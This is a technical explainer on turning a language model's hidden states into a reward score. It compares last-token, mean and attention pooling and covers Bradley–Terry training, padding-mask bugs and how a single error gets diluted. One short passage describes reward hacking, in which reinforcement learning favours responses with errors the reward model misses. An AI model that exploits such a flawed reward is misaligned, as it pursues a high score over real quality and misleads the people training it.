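# Reading a reward from a language model's hidden states: last-token, mean and attention pooling

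## From hidden states to a reward score

A reward model is a language model adapted to grade text instead of writing it. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes such models as proxy objectives, meaning that they stand in for human judgement during training.

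A language model produces one hidden-state vector for every token in a response, so computing a reward requires a rule that reduces these vectors to one score. The simplest rule, last-token pooling, uses only the vector at the last token. Mean pooling averages all the vectors. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with learned weights that let some tokens count more than others. The choice matters most when the evidence about quality is in a few places, as in a long answer with one false claim or a proof with one bad step.

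### Tokens, hidden states and the causal mask

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open models, gives a vocabulary size of about 128,000 tokens. The response's tokens follow the prompt's in a single sequence, which usually ends with a special end-of-sequence token.

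The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between the tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector after the final layer is its hidden state. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and hidden states of 7,168 numbers each, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B has hidden states of 2,048 numbers.

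In the attention step, as *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov et al., 2025) describes it, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It multiplies the token's query with every token's key, rescales the results, and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The token's new vector is the weighted sum of the values. A decoder, the type of transformer behind most chat models, adds a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next word could see that word in its input.

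Because of the causal mask, only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole response, which is the usual argument for computing the reward from it. The mask also makes the prompt's hidden states the same whatever response follows, so they contain no information about that response.

### The reward head

A language model's output layer maps a hidden state to one number per vocabulary entry, and those numbers become the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, the reward head, which maps a hidden state to a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as the standard architecture and notes that scoring then requires only one pass through the model and no text generation.

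The simplest head is linear. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety, gives it as

r = w · h_last + b

where h_last is the hidden state of the last token that is not padding, w is a learned vector of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds everything up. Other designs use a small network with one hidden layer. The head in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) first maps the hidden state to an intermediate vector, bends each entry of that vector with a nonlinear function, and only then takes the weighted sum. *OR Else* (2026) puts a similar head on Llama-3.2-1B, going from 2,048 numbers to 512 and then to one, with about a million parameters to train.

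The two kinds of head differ less than the two ways of training them do. *CRISP* trains the whole language model along with the head, while *OR Else* keeps the language model frozen and trains only the head. A head on a frozen model has to read the evidence from wherever earlier training left it, whereas full training can move the evidence to where the head reads. A result about pooling from one setting may therefore not hold in the other.

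Frozen models can give useful rewards. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a probe, a small classifier on the hidden states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its judgements. The system trained on the probe's rewards scored 0.643 on a science benchmark, while the system trained on the larger model's rewards scored 0.594. The probe also took less than a tenth of the larger model's judging time.

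### Training on comparisons

People find it hard to give a response an absolute grade, and easier to say which of two they prefer. Most reward models therefore learn from pairs, by way of a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e^r, with r the reward model's score, dividing through by the numerator gives

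P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability σ(1.5) is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Training also makes a larger correction when the loss is larger, because the gradient for each pair includes a factor of one minus the probability, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

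The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so the scale has no natural zero. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one public reward model on three sets of human comparisons for *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's account of training an open model. In one set the chosen responses averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In another the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The margins were similar, but the chosen responses in the second set scored far below the rejected ones in the first on average. The two sets have different prompts, and the loss does not constrain how scores for different prompts compare.

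### What the score is for

The most direct use of a reward score is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on competition mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 47.2% of them with a single attempt. Choosing among 64 attempts with the Skywork reward model raised that to 53.4%. With another reward model, Starling-7B, accuracy was 50.4% for four attempts but 49.0% for 64. More attempts produce more correct answers, but also more wrong ones that the reward model may overrate.

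Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the language model itself. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *RRC*). Four responses with scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 get values of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first more likely and the last less likely. The reward model's scores have no fixed zero, but this does no harm here because the subtraction removes any constant added to all of them. The position of zero can matter when developers adjust the raw scores. Chang and colleagues lowered the score of an overlong response only when that score was positive, so which responses were penalized depended on where the reward model's zero happened to lie.

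Reinforcement learning can also reinforce errors that the reward model misses. Responses with such errors are not penalised for them, so training may favour those responses if they are better in other ways or easier to produce. Researchers call the general problem reward hacking. It is why Chang and colleagues placed their learned reward in the last of eight training stages.

As of 2026, developers tend to check responses with a program where possible, by matching a mathematical answer or running tests on code, and use learned rewards for open-ended quality. For these learned rewards, scalar reward models compete with generative ones, which write out a verdict. *DeepSeek-V4* reports replacing scalar models with a generative one, and Nvidia moved from a 72-billion-parameter scalar model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) to a generative judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Some developers, including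 Amazon, still use scalar models. Wang and colleagues found that a generative model's clear lead at ranking responses largely disappeared when they used its preference probabilities as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### One formula for three readouts

The whole step from hidden states to score is the readout. It consists of pooling, which combines many vectors into one, and the reward head, which turns that vector into a number. All three readouts fit one formula:

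r = f( a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + … + a_T h_T )

Here h_t is the hidden state of token t, T is the number of tokens, f is the reward head, and the weights a_t are never negative and sum to one. The readouts differ only in the weights.

| Readout | Weight on token t |
|---|---|
| Last token | 1 for the final real token, 0 for all others |
| Masked mean | 1/T for each of the T response tokens, 0 for all others |
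| Attention | computed from the hidden states by learned parameters, often with a softmax |

Max pooling, which Ennadir and colleagues also analyse, takes the largest value in each coordinate separately. Different coordinates may therefore come from different tokens, so no single weight describes a token's contribution to the result.

With a linear head, it makes no difference whether the readout averages the vectors and scores the result, or scores every token and averages the scores:

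w · (a_1 h_1 + … + a_T h_T) + b = a_1 (w · h_1 + b) + … + a_T (w · h_T + b)

The two sides agree because multiplication by w distributes over the sum, and because the weights sum to one, so that the constant b counts exactly once. It follows that every token has a score of its own, w · h_t + b, and the response's score is a weighted average of these. The reward model of Guo and colleagues works this way. It computes a score and a gate between 0 and 1 for each token, both by linear maps, and divides the gated sum of the scores by the sum of the gates. (Its token vectors join the hidden states of all layers, not just the last.)

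With a nonlinear head, averaging the hidden states before scoring can give a different reward from scoring each token and then averaging. For example, two tokens with equal weights might have the single numbers 3 and −1 as hidden states, and the head might keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Averaging first gives 1, which the head leaves unchanged. Scoring first gives 3 and 0, which average to 1.5. The order also matters when a logistic function is applied at the end to produce a probability. Lambert describes a reward model for reasoning tasks that averages the token scores and then converts the average into one probability, and warns that this differs from averaging the tokens' probabilities. With scores of 3 and −1, the first method gives 0.73 and the second gives 0.61. "Mean pooling" with a nonlinear head can therefore refer to two different models. The last-token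 readout doesn't have this ambiguity because it scores only one vector.

vLLM, a program for serving language models, also separates reward models that return a score per sequence from those that return a score per token. Its *Reward Usages* documentation gives a setting for each. When vLLM converts an ordinary language model into a sequence scorer, it uses the last token by default.

### Padding masks and response masks

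Hardware processes many sequences at once in a rectangular block, so shorter sequences need filler tokens to match the length of the longest. A padding mask marks real tokens with 1 and filler with 0. For example, if a 6-token prompt has two responses of 4 and 10 tokens, the full sequences have 10 and 16 tokens, and the shorter one gets 6 filler tokens at its end. A last-token readout that always used position 16 would score filler in the shorter sequence. Lambert's sample code instead adds up the mask to count the real tokens and takes the hidden state at the last of them.

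An average needs the padding mask too, and it also requires deciding whether to include the prompt. A response mask leaves the prompt out by marking only the response's tokens with 1. In the example, a plain average over the shorter sequence's 16 positions would give its response 25% of the weight. The padding mask raises that share to 40%, and the response mask raises it to 100%. Leaving out the prompt's hidden states loses no information about the response, because the causal mask prevents them from containing any. The average still includes information about the prompt, because the response's hidden states took it in through attention. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of last-token and mean pooling outside reward modelling, leaves out the prompt's states by default.

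Training losses also use masks of this kind. The reasoning reward model in Lambert's chapter is trained on a label for every response token, and a mask excludes the prompt tokens from the loss.

### A running example

A simple example helps compare the three readouts. The head is linear, so every token has its own score. One response has T tokens, one of which is wrong, such as a false digit in a calculation. The wrong token scores −10 and the others score +1. The competing response has no errors and scores +1 at every token. A good reward model should prefer it by a clear margin.

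Under the common formula, the flawless response scores 1 whatever the weights, because its score is an average of ones. If the wrong token has weight a, the flawed response scores (1 − a) − 10a = 1 − 11a, so the margin between the two is 11a. When a is zero, the margin is zero and the Bradley–Terry probability is one half, so the reward model cannot distinguish the responses. A weight of 0.1 gives a margin of 1.1 and a probability of 0.75. A plain average gives the wrong token a weight of 1/T, so the margin shrinks as the response grows, an effect known as dilution.

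The example treats the error as if it affected only one hidden state, but in a real model every later token can attend to the wrong one, so later states may also reflect the error. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, shows this with a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and an answer that has 10 where 8 belongs. Nikulkov had trained a reward model to give meaningful scores at every token. Its score fell sharply at the wrong number and only partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed, so the mistake still lowered the scores of later tokens. A last-token readout can therefore penalise an error made hundreds of tokens earlier, provided the last hidden state still contains information about it. A standard reward model, trained only on its final score, gave noisy token scores on the same answer, so scores as tidy as those in the earlier example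 should not be expected by default.

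## Reading the score at the last token

The last-token readout computes the reward from h_T alone, where T is the position of the last token that isn't padding. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss uses only this score for each response. The gradient reaches earlier positions because h_T depends on every earlier token through attention. However, the loss doesn't train the head to give meaningful scores at those positions.

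Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts and printed the scores that a 1-billion-parameter reward model gave to tokens in one summary. The first six tokens scored between −4.47 and −7.04. The last word scored −1.83, the question mark after it 0.24, and the end-of-sequence token 0.65, which is the only score used as the reward. The scores before the end token were almost always negative in every model they trained, so code that reads the score a few positions too early can give a good summary a very low reward.

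### Three meanings of "last"

"The last token" can mean the last word or punctuation mark of the answer, the end-of-sequence token that follows it, or the last position that isn't padding. Most code uses the last non-padding position. Whether it holds an end-of-sequence token or a full stop depends on how the developer prepared the text.

In a Hugging Face forum thread, *When training Llama for sequence classification, should the final token be an EOS?*, a user confused by this ambiguity guessed that the documentation meant the last ordinary token, because it didn't mention the end token. Huang and colleagues instead append an end token to every response and read the score there. They suspect that the exact token matters little as long as every response ends with the same one. They also cite a remark by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's newer systems read the reward at a special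 token reserved for that purpose.

### Finding the position in code

Many open reward models use Transformers, a software library from the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation describes the rule: if the configuration defines a padding token, the model finds the last token in each row that isn't padding. The library's shared source code, from Hugging Face (2025), does this in four steps, which in simplified form are:

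```
scores = head(hidden_states)         # a score at every position
real   = (token_ids != pad_id)       # 1 for real tokens, 0 for padding
last   = argmax(positions * real)    # the rightmost real token
reward = scores[last]
```

The code scores every position but keeps only one score. The third line multiplies each position's index by 1 for a real token or 0 for padding, so the largest result is the index of the rightmost real token.

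An older rule finds the last token by counting the real tokens and subtracting one, since positions start at zero. Lambert's sample code also relies on a count. Counting works only if the padding is on the right. Reward-model training usually pads on the right, but text generation needs the padding on the left so that each prompt ends where its response will begin. The table compares the two rules on rows of seven tokens, numbered 0 to 6.

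| Case | Tokens in the row | Rightmost non-padding token | Count minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the right | prompt, prompt, 42, full stop, end, pad, pad | end (4) | end (4) |
| Padding on the left | pad, pad, prompt, prompt, 42, full stop, end | end (6) | 42 (4) |
| Padding and end share an id | prompt, prompt, 42, full stop, end, end, end | full stop (3) | full stop (3) |
| Response cut off | prompt, prompt, so, the, total, is, just | just (6) | just (6) |

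In the left-padded row, the counting rule reads the score two positions too early because there are two padding tokens. With more padding, it would read a score from the prompt. The program doesn't crash, because every position has a score. Rocketknight1, a developer at Hugging Face, changed the selection across the library's classification models in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (2025). One model for biomedical text kept the counting rule until Sun replaced it in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* (2026) and noted that it had returned "silently wrong logits and loss".

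If the code finds the correct token, it hardly matters which side the padding is on. Huang and colleagues compared left and right padding with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model and found an average difference in reward of about 0.0005.

Without a defined padding token, the code cannot locate the end of a short row. The GPT-2 documentation describes a fallback that takes the last position in each row, which is wrong for any row with padding on the right. The shared code instead stops with an error if a batch contains more than one row. It still uses the last position, with a warning, when a program supplies vectors rather than token ids.

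### When padding and the end token share an id

GPT-2's default configuration defines an end token but no padding token, so people often use the end token as padding. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a tutorial that builds a reward model, does this. The code above then treats the real end token as padding too, and reads the score at the full stop instead.

Reading the score at the last ordinary token is harmless if training used the same rule, because the reward model learned to produce its score there. Problems arise when the rule changes between training and use. If a reward model is trained with a separate padding token and then run with a shared one, its score comes from a position that the training loss did not use. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the reward would be 0.24 instead of 0.65. This change is small, but its size can vary between responses, so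 it can alter which of two similar responses scores higher.

Other code, such as a script by vwxyzjn (the GitHub account that hosts the code of Huang and colleagues), searches in the opposite direction. It finds the first padding token after a given starting point and steps back by one. If all the padding is on the right, the search can start at the beginning of the row. Starting there is safe if the padding and end tokens are different, as in that script, but not if they are the same and the text contains end tokens in the middle. Some reward models put an end token after the prompt and another after the response. With a shared token, the search would stop at the first one and read the score at the last token of the prompt.

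Reading the score at a prompt token would stop training completely. The prompt's hidden states are the same for both responses, so the two scores would be equal whatever the parameters, and the gradient would be zero. A search from the right would skip the shared end tokens and read the score at the last word of the response.

The padding mask is more reliable because it records which positions are filler regardless of their ids. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* switched to the mask in a different part of the Transformers library. Qwen3 models use the same id for padding and another special token, so a check based on ids had warned about padding that wasn't there. The classification code still compares ids, even though it receives the mask.

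Sharing an id can also damage the model that writes the responses. Training code usually excludes padding from the loss, so with a shared id it excludes the end token as well. Huang and colleagues warn that the model then doesn't learn to stop and often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

### Responses cut off before the end token

When a response reaches the length limit, its last real token may be in the middle of a sentence. The readout still returns a number, but Huang and colleagues call the reward undefined in this case because their loss applied only at end tokens. In their printed example, a summary cut off after its fifth or sixth token would have scored about −7. This score would penalize the unfinished summary only by an accident of training, and another reward model might give high scores at the same positions.

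They replace the score of any response without an end token with −1, which they believe OpenAI's original project also did. This gives every response a defined reward and encourages the model to finish within the limit, 53 tokens in their setup. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, similarly recommends using the reward model only on responses whose end token the language model generated.

A fixed score of −1 discourages unfinished responses only if finished ones usually score higher. Huang and colleagues shift their rewards so that human-written summaries average zero, but for one post their largest reward model gave −1.66 to the human-written summary and −3.42 to the summary from the model before reinforcement learning. An unfinished summary with a fixed score of −1 would have scored higher than both.

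Prompts can also be too long, and careless truncation could remove the response's end token. Huang and colleagues limit the prompt to 512 tokens by removing whole paragraphs from the end of the Reddit post, which leaves the response and its end token intact.

### The transformer as its own pooler

The best argument for reading only the last token's hidden state is that the transformer has already done the pooling. In each layer, the attention step gives the last token a weighted average of all the tokens' value vectors, which is the same operation that an attention readout performs. The weight on token i is proportional to exp(q_T · k_i / √d), where q_T is the last token's query, k_i is the key of token i and d is the number of entries in each of those vectors. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. An 8-billion-parameter model such as Skywork's reward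 model has 32 layers, so an attention readout would add one more round to the 32 already done.

Suppose the response in the running example has 100 tokens, and the wrong token's key matches the last token's query well enough that its q_T · k_i / √d is 8 higher than that of each of the other 99. Since e^8 is about 2,981, the wrong token gets a weight of 2,981 / (2,981 + 99), or about 0.97, compared with 0.01 in a plain average. If the value vectors carry the token scores from the example, the margin of 11a is about 10.6 instead of 0.11.

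An end token makes the argument tighter. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the inside of reward models, splits the last token's hidden state into its starting vector and the vectors that each layer adds to it. Apart from a final normalization step, the reward is then

r = w · h_start + the sum over layers of (w · attention output + w · feed-forward output) + b

If two responses end with the same end token, the starting vector h_start at that position is the same for both. The feed-forward steps work on one position at a time, so they can't bring in information from other positions. Any difference between the two rewards must therefore have reached the last position through attention. If the score is read at the last ordinary token instead, some of the difference may come from that token itself, since one response may end with a full stop and the other with a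 digit, and those tokens start from different vectors.

All of this assumes that training updates the whole model, so that the last token's queries can learn to attend to evidence of quality. In a frozen model, those queries have been trained only for next-token prediction.

Nadaf also measured how the preference builds up across layers by applying the reward head to the last token's vector after each one. On about 695 pairs of responses, Skywork's reward model reached half of its final score gap only about 90% of the way through its layers. A second model, ArmoRM, reached that point 64% to 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of pair. The head measures a single direction, so it may miss evidence of quality that earlier layers hold in other directions and a late layer converts to that one.

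Huang and colleagues compared the reward read at the end token with the implicit reward from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward adds up, over every token of the response, how much more likely the trained model makes that token than the original model did. It predicted human choices less accurately than the end-token reward at all three model sizes and with four random seeds. This comparison bears on the question indirectly, because the two methods also differ in other ways. For example, a reward head can change a score with a small adjustment to w, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

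### Using attention as token weights

If the last token pools information from the other tokens through attention, its attention weights might show which tokens contributed to the reward. Reinforcement learning normally gives the language model one reward at the end of a response, with no separate reward for each token. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the attention weights to divide this reward among the tokens. It takes the final token's weights in the reward model's last layer, averages them over the attention heads, and rescales them to sum to one over the response. Each token then gets its weight times the final reward. With a reward of 2 and weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the four tokens get 0.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

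Adding token rewards to the usual reward at the end provably doesn't change which language model is optimal. The weights that divide the reward among the tokens sum to one, so the token rewards add up to the original reward. Adding them therefore doubles every response's total and keeps the ranking the same. The formal proof uses a known theorem on reward shaping. A variant avoids the doubling by splitting a fixed total between the token rewards and the final reward. In three experiments, including one on dialogue, training was faster and more stable with the token rewards.

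The proof holds for any weights that sum to one, including equal weights, so it is not evidence that attention finds the important tokens. The faster training is some evidence that it does. But attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a reward of the same sign as the whole response. A large weight can therefore indicate that a token mattered a great deal, but not whether it helped or hurt. In the running example, if the last token put 97% of its attention on the error and the response's overall reward was positive, the error would get 97% of the credit.

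The weights also come from the last layer, where each token's vector already contains information from earlier tokens, so a large weight on a full stop may reflect the sentence before it.

Nadaf's results are another reason for caution, although they concern layers rather than tokens. Nadaf measured how much each attention and feed-forward step added to the reward, then swapped that step's output between a preferred and a rejected response to see how far the reward moved. The size of a step's addition was a poor guide to the effect of swapping it, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On a helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward step in Skywork's model made the largest addition, 5.60, but swapping the first feed-forward step had the largest effect, 30.31.

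Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, with other steps compensating when one late step changes. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for the last feed-forward step, because only normalization and the reward head come after it. If swapping that step's output barely changes the reward, either the step adds about the same amount to both responses or the swap failed to line up their final tokens, which have different positions when the lengths differ. The test used only one pair per category for each model, which is enough to show that a large internal contribution needn't mean a large causal effect, but not to show how often this happens.

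### Does the last token neglect earlier text?

Although the last token can attend to the whole sequence, it may not learn to do so. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, argues that reward models rely too heavily on late tokens. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people chose between two replies, then divided each test sequence, prompt and response together, into ten equal stages and measured the attention each stage received. Cumulative attention grew fairly steadily from stage to stage when the model chose correctly, but attention jumped in the late stages when it chose wrongly.

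In a second test, Zang masked the stages one by one, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed roughly stable at first and fell sharply only after 80% of the sequence was masked. Zang concludes that attention to early text is too weak and attributes this to the causal mask, which supposedly "prevents interaction with preceding tokens".

The causal mask hides only later tokens, so the last token can attend to all the earlier text. If it gives early text little weight, the model learned that weighting. The mask does have a drawback, because the model computes the prompt's hidden states without access to the response. It can't revise them in light of the answer, so they must already contain whatever the later tokens might need.

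The masking test has a different problem. In HH-RLHF, the two candidates share the whole conversation up to the final reply, so when that conversation is long, the first 80% of the sequence may be identical for both. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, and much of what separates a good reply from a bad one is visible in the reply itself. Even an ideal judge might therefore keep most of its accuracy without the shared text. The sharp drop could mark only the point where masking reaches text that differs between the candidates.

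In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner version of this experiment on the same dataset. They removed only the shared context, again from the front, and left both replies whole.

| Share of context removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.88% |
| 90% | 68.48% |
| 97% | 61.84% |

Since guessing gives 50%, the reward model kept 84% of its advantage over chance after losing the first 90% of the context. Dou and colleagues interpret this as a learned shortcut, in which the model scores the reply mostly without using the context. The results support that to a degree, but the last few percent of the context clearly matter. Removing the first 90% lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing another 7% lowered it by 6.6 more. The user's latest question is usually at the end of the context. Dou and colleagues also found that the passages relevant to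 judging a reply tend to come late in the context, so a model that relies most on the end has learned a real pattern in the data.

Neither test shows whether the last-token score gives too little weight to the early part of a long *response*, which is the bigger worry for this readout. Testing that would require masking the beginning of each response while keeping the prompt, so that the masked text differs between the candidates.

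Dou and colleagues also measured attention directly. In layers 25 to 28, most of the attention went to special tokens, with 33% going to the token that opens the sequence and 27% to the end token between context and reply. The context and the reply got about 20% each. Low attention to the context's own tokens doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the context, because the end token after the context can attend to all of it, and the last token may get a summary of the context from there.

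They report that the model attends more to the context when it judges correctly. But the plotted shares for the ten context segments add up to about one for both correct and incorrect judgements, so they can show which parts of the context received attention, but not whether the context received more overall.

Their hand-edited examples are more persuasive. They took replies that suited the conversation, changed the conversation so that the replies no longer fitted, and found that the rewards stayed relatively high. In one example the reward rose from 2.87 to 2.95. The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain this, because it never directly trains the model to lower a reply's score when the prompt changes. A model with a different pooling rule but the same loss and data would also lack this training.

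Both teams tried to fix the problem by training the attention, and kept the last-token readout. Zang trained the reward model's queries and keys to imitate the attention patterns of a small teacher model without a causal mask. Average accuracy over six test categories rose from 64.8% to 68.1%. The improved reward model still used a causal mask when it scored responses, so this gain did not require removing the mask from the reward model.

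Dou and colleagues added two terms to the loss. One increases the end token's attention to relevant parts of the context, and the other keeps that attention from concentrating on a few tokens. A separate language model selects the relevant parts. Average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. In summarization, where the reply depends heavily on the source text, a language model trained with the new rewards won 62% of comparisons against one trained with the standard rewards and lost 29%. Some of the benefit came from the separate model's selections. On familiar prompts, the win rate was 63.8% when GPT-4o selected the relevant parts and 57.5% without this selection. All of these experiments started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

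## Averaging over the response tokens

Mean pooling gives every response token the same weight, so text near the beginning can affect the score without passing through the last token's attention, which *You Only Judge Once* and many other reward models rely on. The drawback is that tokens containing a decisive error get no more weight than the rest.

### The masked mean

Let m_t be 1 for each token that the average should include and 0 for every other token. The masked mean is

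h_mean = (m_1 h_1 + … + m_L h_L) / (m_1 + … + m_L)

where L is the length of the whole sequence, with prompt and padding. The denominator counts the included tokens, so extra padding changes nothing. *AdaJudge* (2026), a reward model that combines last-token, mean and attention pooling, uses this formula for its mean.

A mask that removes only padding leaves the prompt in the average. Suppose the head is linear, the P prompt tokens have an average score of p, and the T response tokens have an average score of r. The reward is then

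(P·p + T·r) / (P + T)

The causal mask keeps the prompt's hidden states the same whichever response follows. If two responses to the same prompt are equally long, the prompt's contribution to their rewards therefore cancels when the rewards are compared. Averaging over the prompt and response tokens, instead of the response tokens alone, multiplies the margin between the rewards by T / (P + T), where P is the number of prompt tokens and T is the number of tokens in each response. With a 300-token prompt and 100-token responses, this reduces the margin by three quarters.

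If the responses differ in length, the prompt's contribution to the average no longer cancels. Suppose a 100-token prompt has an average score of 0, and two responses have tokens that all score 1. A 100-token response gets a reward of 0.5 and a 300-token response gets 0.75, so the longer one ranks higher although its tokens score the same. If the prompt's average were 2, the rewards would be 1.5 and 1.25, and the shorter one would rank higher. With a response mask, both responses get a reward of 1 in either case.

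A separate average over the prompt tokens can still be useful. *AdaJudge* computes one as an indicator of the kind of task being scored and uses it when combining its three kinds of pooling.

### What equal weights assume

Averaging works best when every token carries a little evidence of the same kind. Suppose tokens in the better of two responses score 0.2 higher on average, but each token's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing one token from each response ranks the responses correctly 56% of the time. If the random variations are independent, comparing averages over 100 tokens raises this to 92%, because the variations largely cancel while the difference of 0.2 remains.

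Hidden states in the same response aren't independent, since they all draw on the same earlier text. If the random variations of any two tokens had a correlation of just 0.1, the 92% would fall to about 67%, and adding more tokens would hardly raise it.

The assumption that evidence is spread across the response fits tone and fluency fairly well, but it fits a false date in a good essay badly. *AdaJudge* uses the mean for style and coherence, the last token for the accuracy of reasoning, and attention pooling for isolated anomalies. *NV-Embed* (2024), which describes a model that turns texts into vectors for search and similar tasks, warns that averaging "may dilute the important information from key phrases" and that the end token's vector may depend too heavily on the end of the text.

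Another reason to average with a frozen model is that earlier training shaped each hidden state to predict the next token, so the last one may contain more information about what comes next than about the text so far. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) offers this explanation for why averaging over each step of an AI agent's work located mistakes better than using the step's last token.

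### Training signal at every position

With a linear head, a small change to any response token's hidden state changes the score by w/T times that change. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, every hidden state in the chosen response therefore receives the same direct gradient,

−(1 − q) · w / T

where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct choice. In the rejected response the sign is reversed and T is that response's length. With the last-token readout, the final position receives the whole gradient, −(1 − q) · w, and earlier positions receive theirs only through attention.

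Even with a nonlinear head, every token's hidden state receives the same gradient from the head if the averaging comes first, because the head receives only the average. This gradient therefore can't single out the wrong token. If training updates the whole model, the gradient continues into the layers below, which can learn to give informative tokens more extreme hidden states. If the model is frozen, each update moves a linear head's w along the difference between the two responses' average hidden states.

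A gradient at every position also doesn't guarantee a meaningful score at every position. The loss depends only on the average, so token scores of 3 and −1 give the same loss as scores of 1 and 1.

Averaging handles early tokens poorly. The first response token can attend only to the prompt and itself, yet its hidden state gets the same weight as that of the last token, which can attend to the whole response. If two responses to a prompt begin with the same tokens, the causal mask makes their hidden states identical for those tokens. The shared tokens add nothing to the margin but still count in the denominator. If two 100-token responses share their first 40 tokens, the margin between them is only 60% of what an average over the remaining 60 would give.

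One remedy is to give later tokens more weight, as *WPN* (2024) does in a method for making language models forget selected text. If the weight grows in proportion to the token's position, the second half of a 100-token response gets about 75% of the weight. This helps little when only one token is wrong, because even the last of T tokens has a weight of only 2/(T + 1), just under twice its weight in a plain average.

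Another remedy is to feed the text to the model twice and average only over the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole first copy. This makes the input about twice as long. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) uses this approach for text embeddings.

### How one error fades

In the running example, where the wrong token scores −10 and the others +1, a plain average gives a margin of 11/T. The last column of the table shows the chance that the flawless response still scores higher when independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each token's score.

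| Response tokens | Margin | Bradley–Terry probability | Chance of correct order with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.634 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.527 | 78% |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.506 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 0.0055 | 0.501 | 57% |

Without noise, a margin of 0.0055 would be enough for best-of-N sampling, which needs only the correct order. With noise, dilution is harmful because the margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the response's length, while the noise shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the length. A larger w would raise the Bradley–Terry probability, but it would increase the noise by the same factor as the margin and leave the last column unchanged.

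Longer responses also make the error harder to learn from. The factor (1 − q)/T in the gradient at the wrong token falls from about 0.018 at 20 tokens to about 0.00025 at 2,000 tokens, which is 73 times smaller.

Summing the token scores instead of averaging them would keep the margin at 11 for any length, but it would also reward longer responses. A flawless 20-token response would score 20, while a 40-token response with one error would score 39 − 10 = 29 and rank higher.

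These figures leave out the error's effect on later tokens. If each of s later tokens loses d points because of it, the margin becomes

(11 + d·s) / T

Suppose the error comes halfway through 2,000 tokens and lowers every later score by 0.5. The margin is then 511/2,000, or about 0.26, which is 46 times the original margin. As the response gets longer with the error still at the halfway point, the margin approaches 0.25 instead of zero.

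This protection depends on how long the effect lasts. If the later scores recovered after 100 tokens, as they partly did in Nikulkov's Fibonacci example, the margin would be only about 0.03. An error ten tokens before the end can affect few later scores, so its margin would be 0.008. The mean can therefore penalize an early slip more than a wrong final answer.

Training the whole model can make the effect of an error last longer, because the gradient pushes the score down at every position after the error. If the model is frozen, the average reflects only the effect that the error already has on later hidden states.

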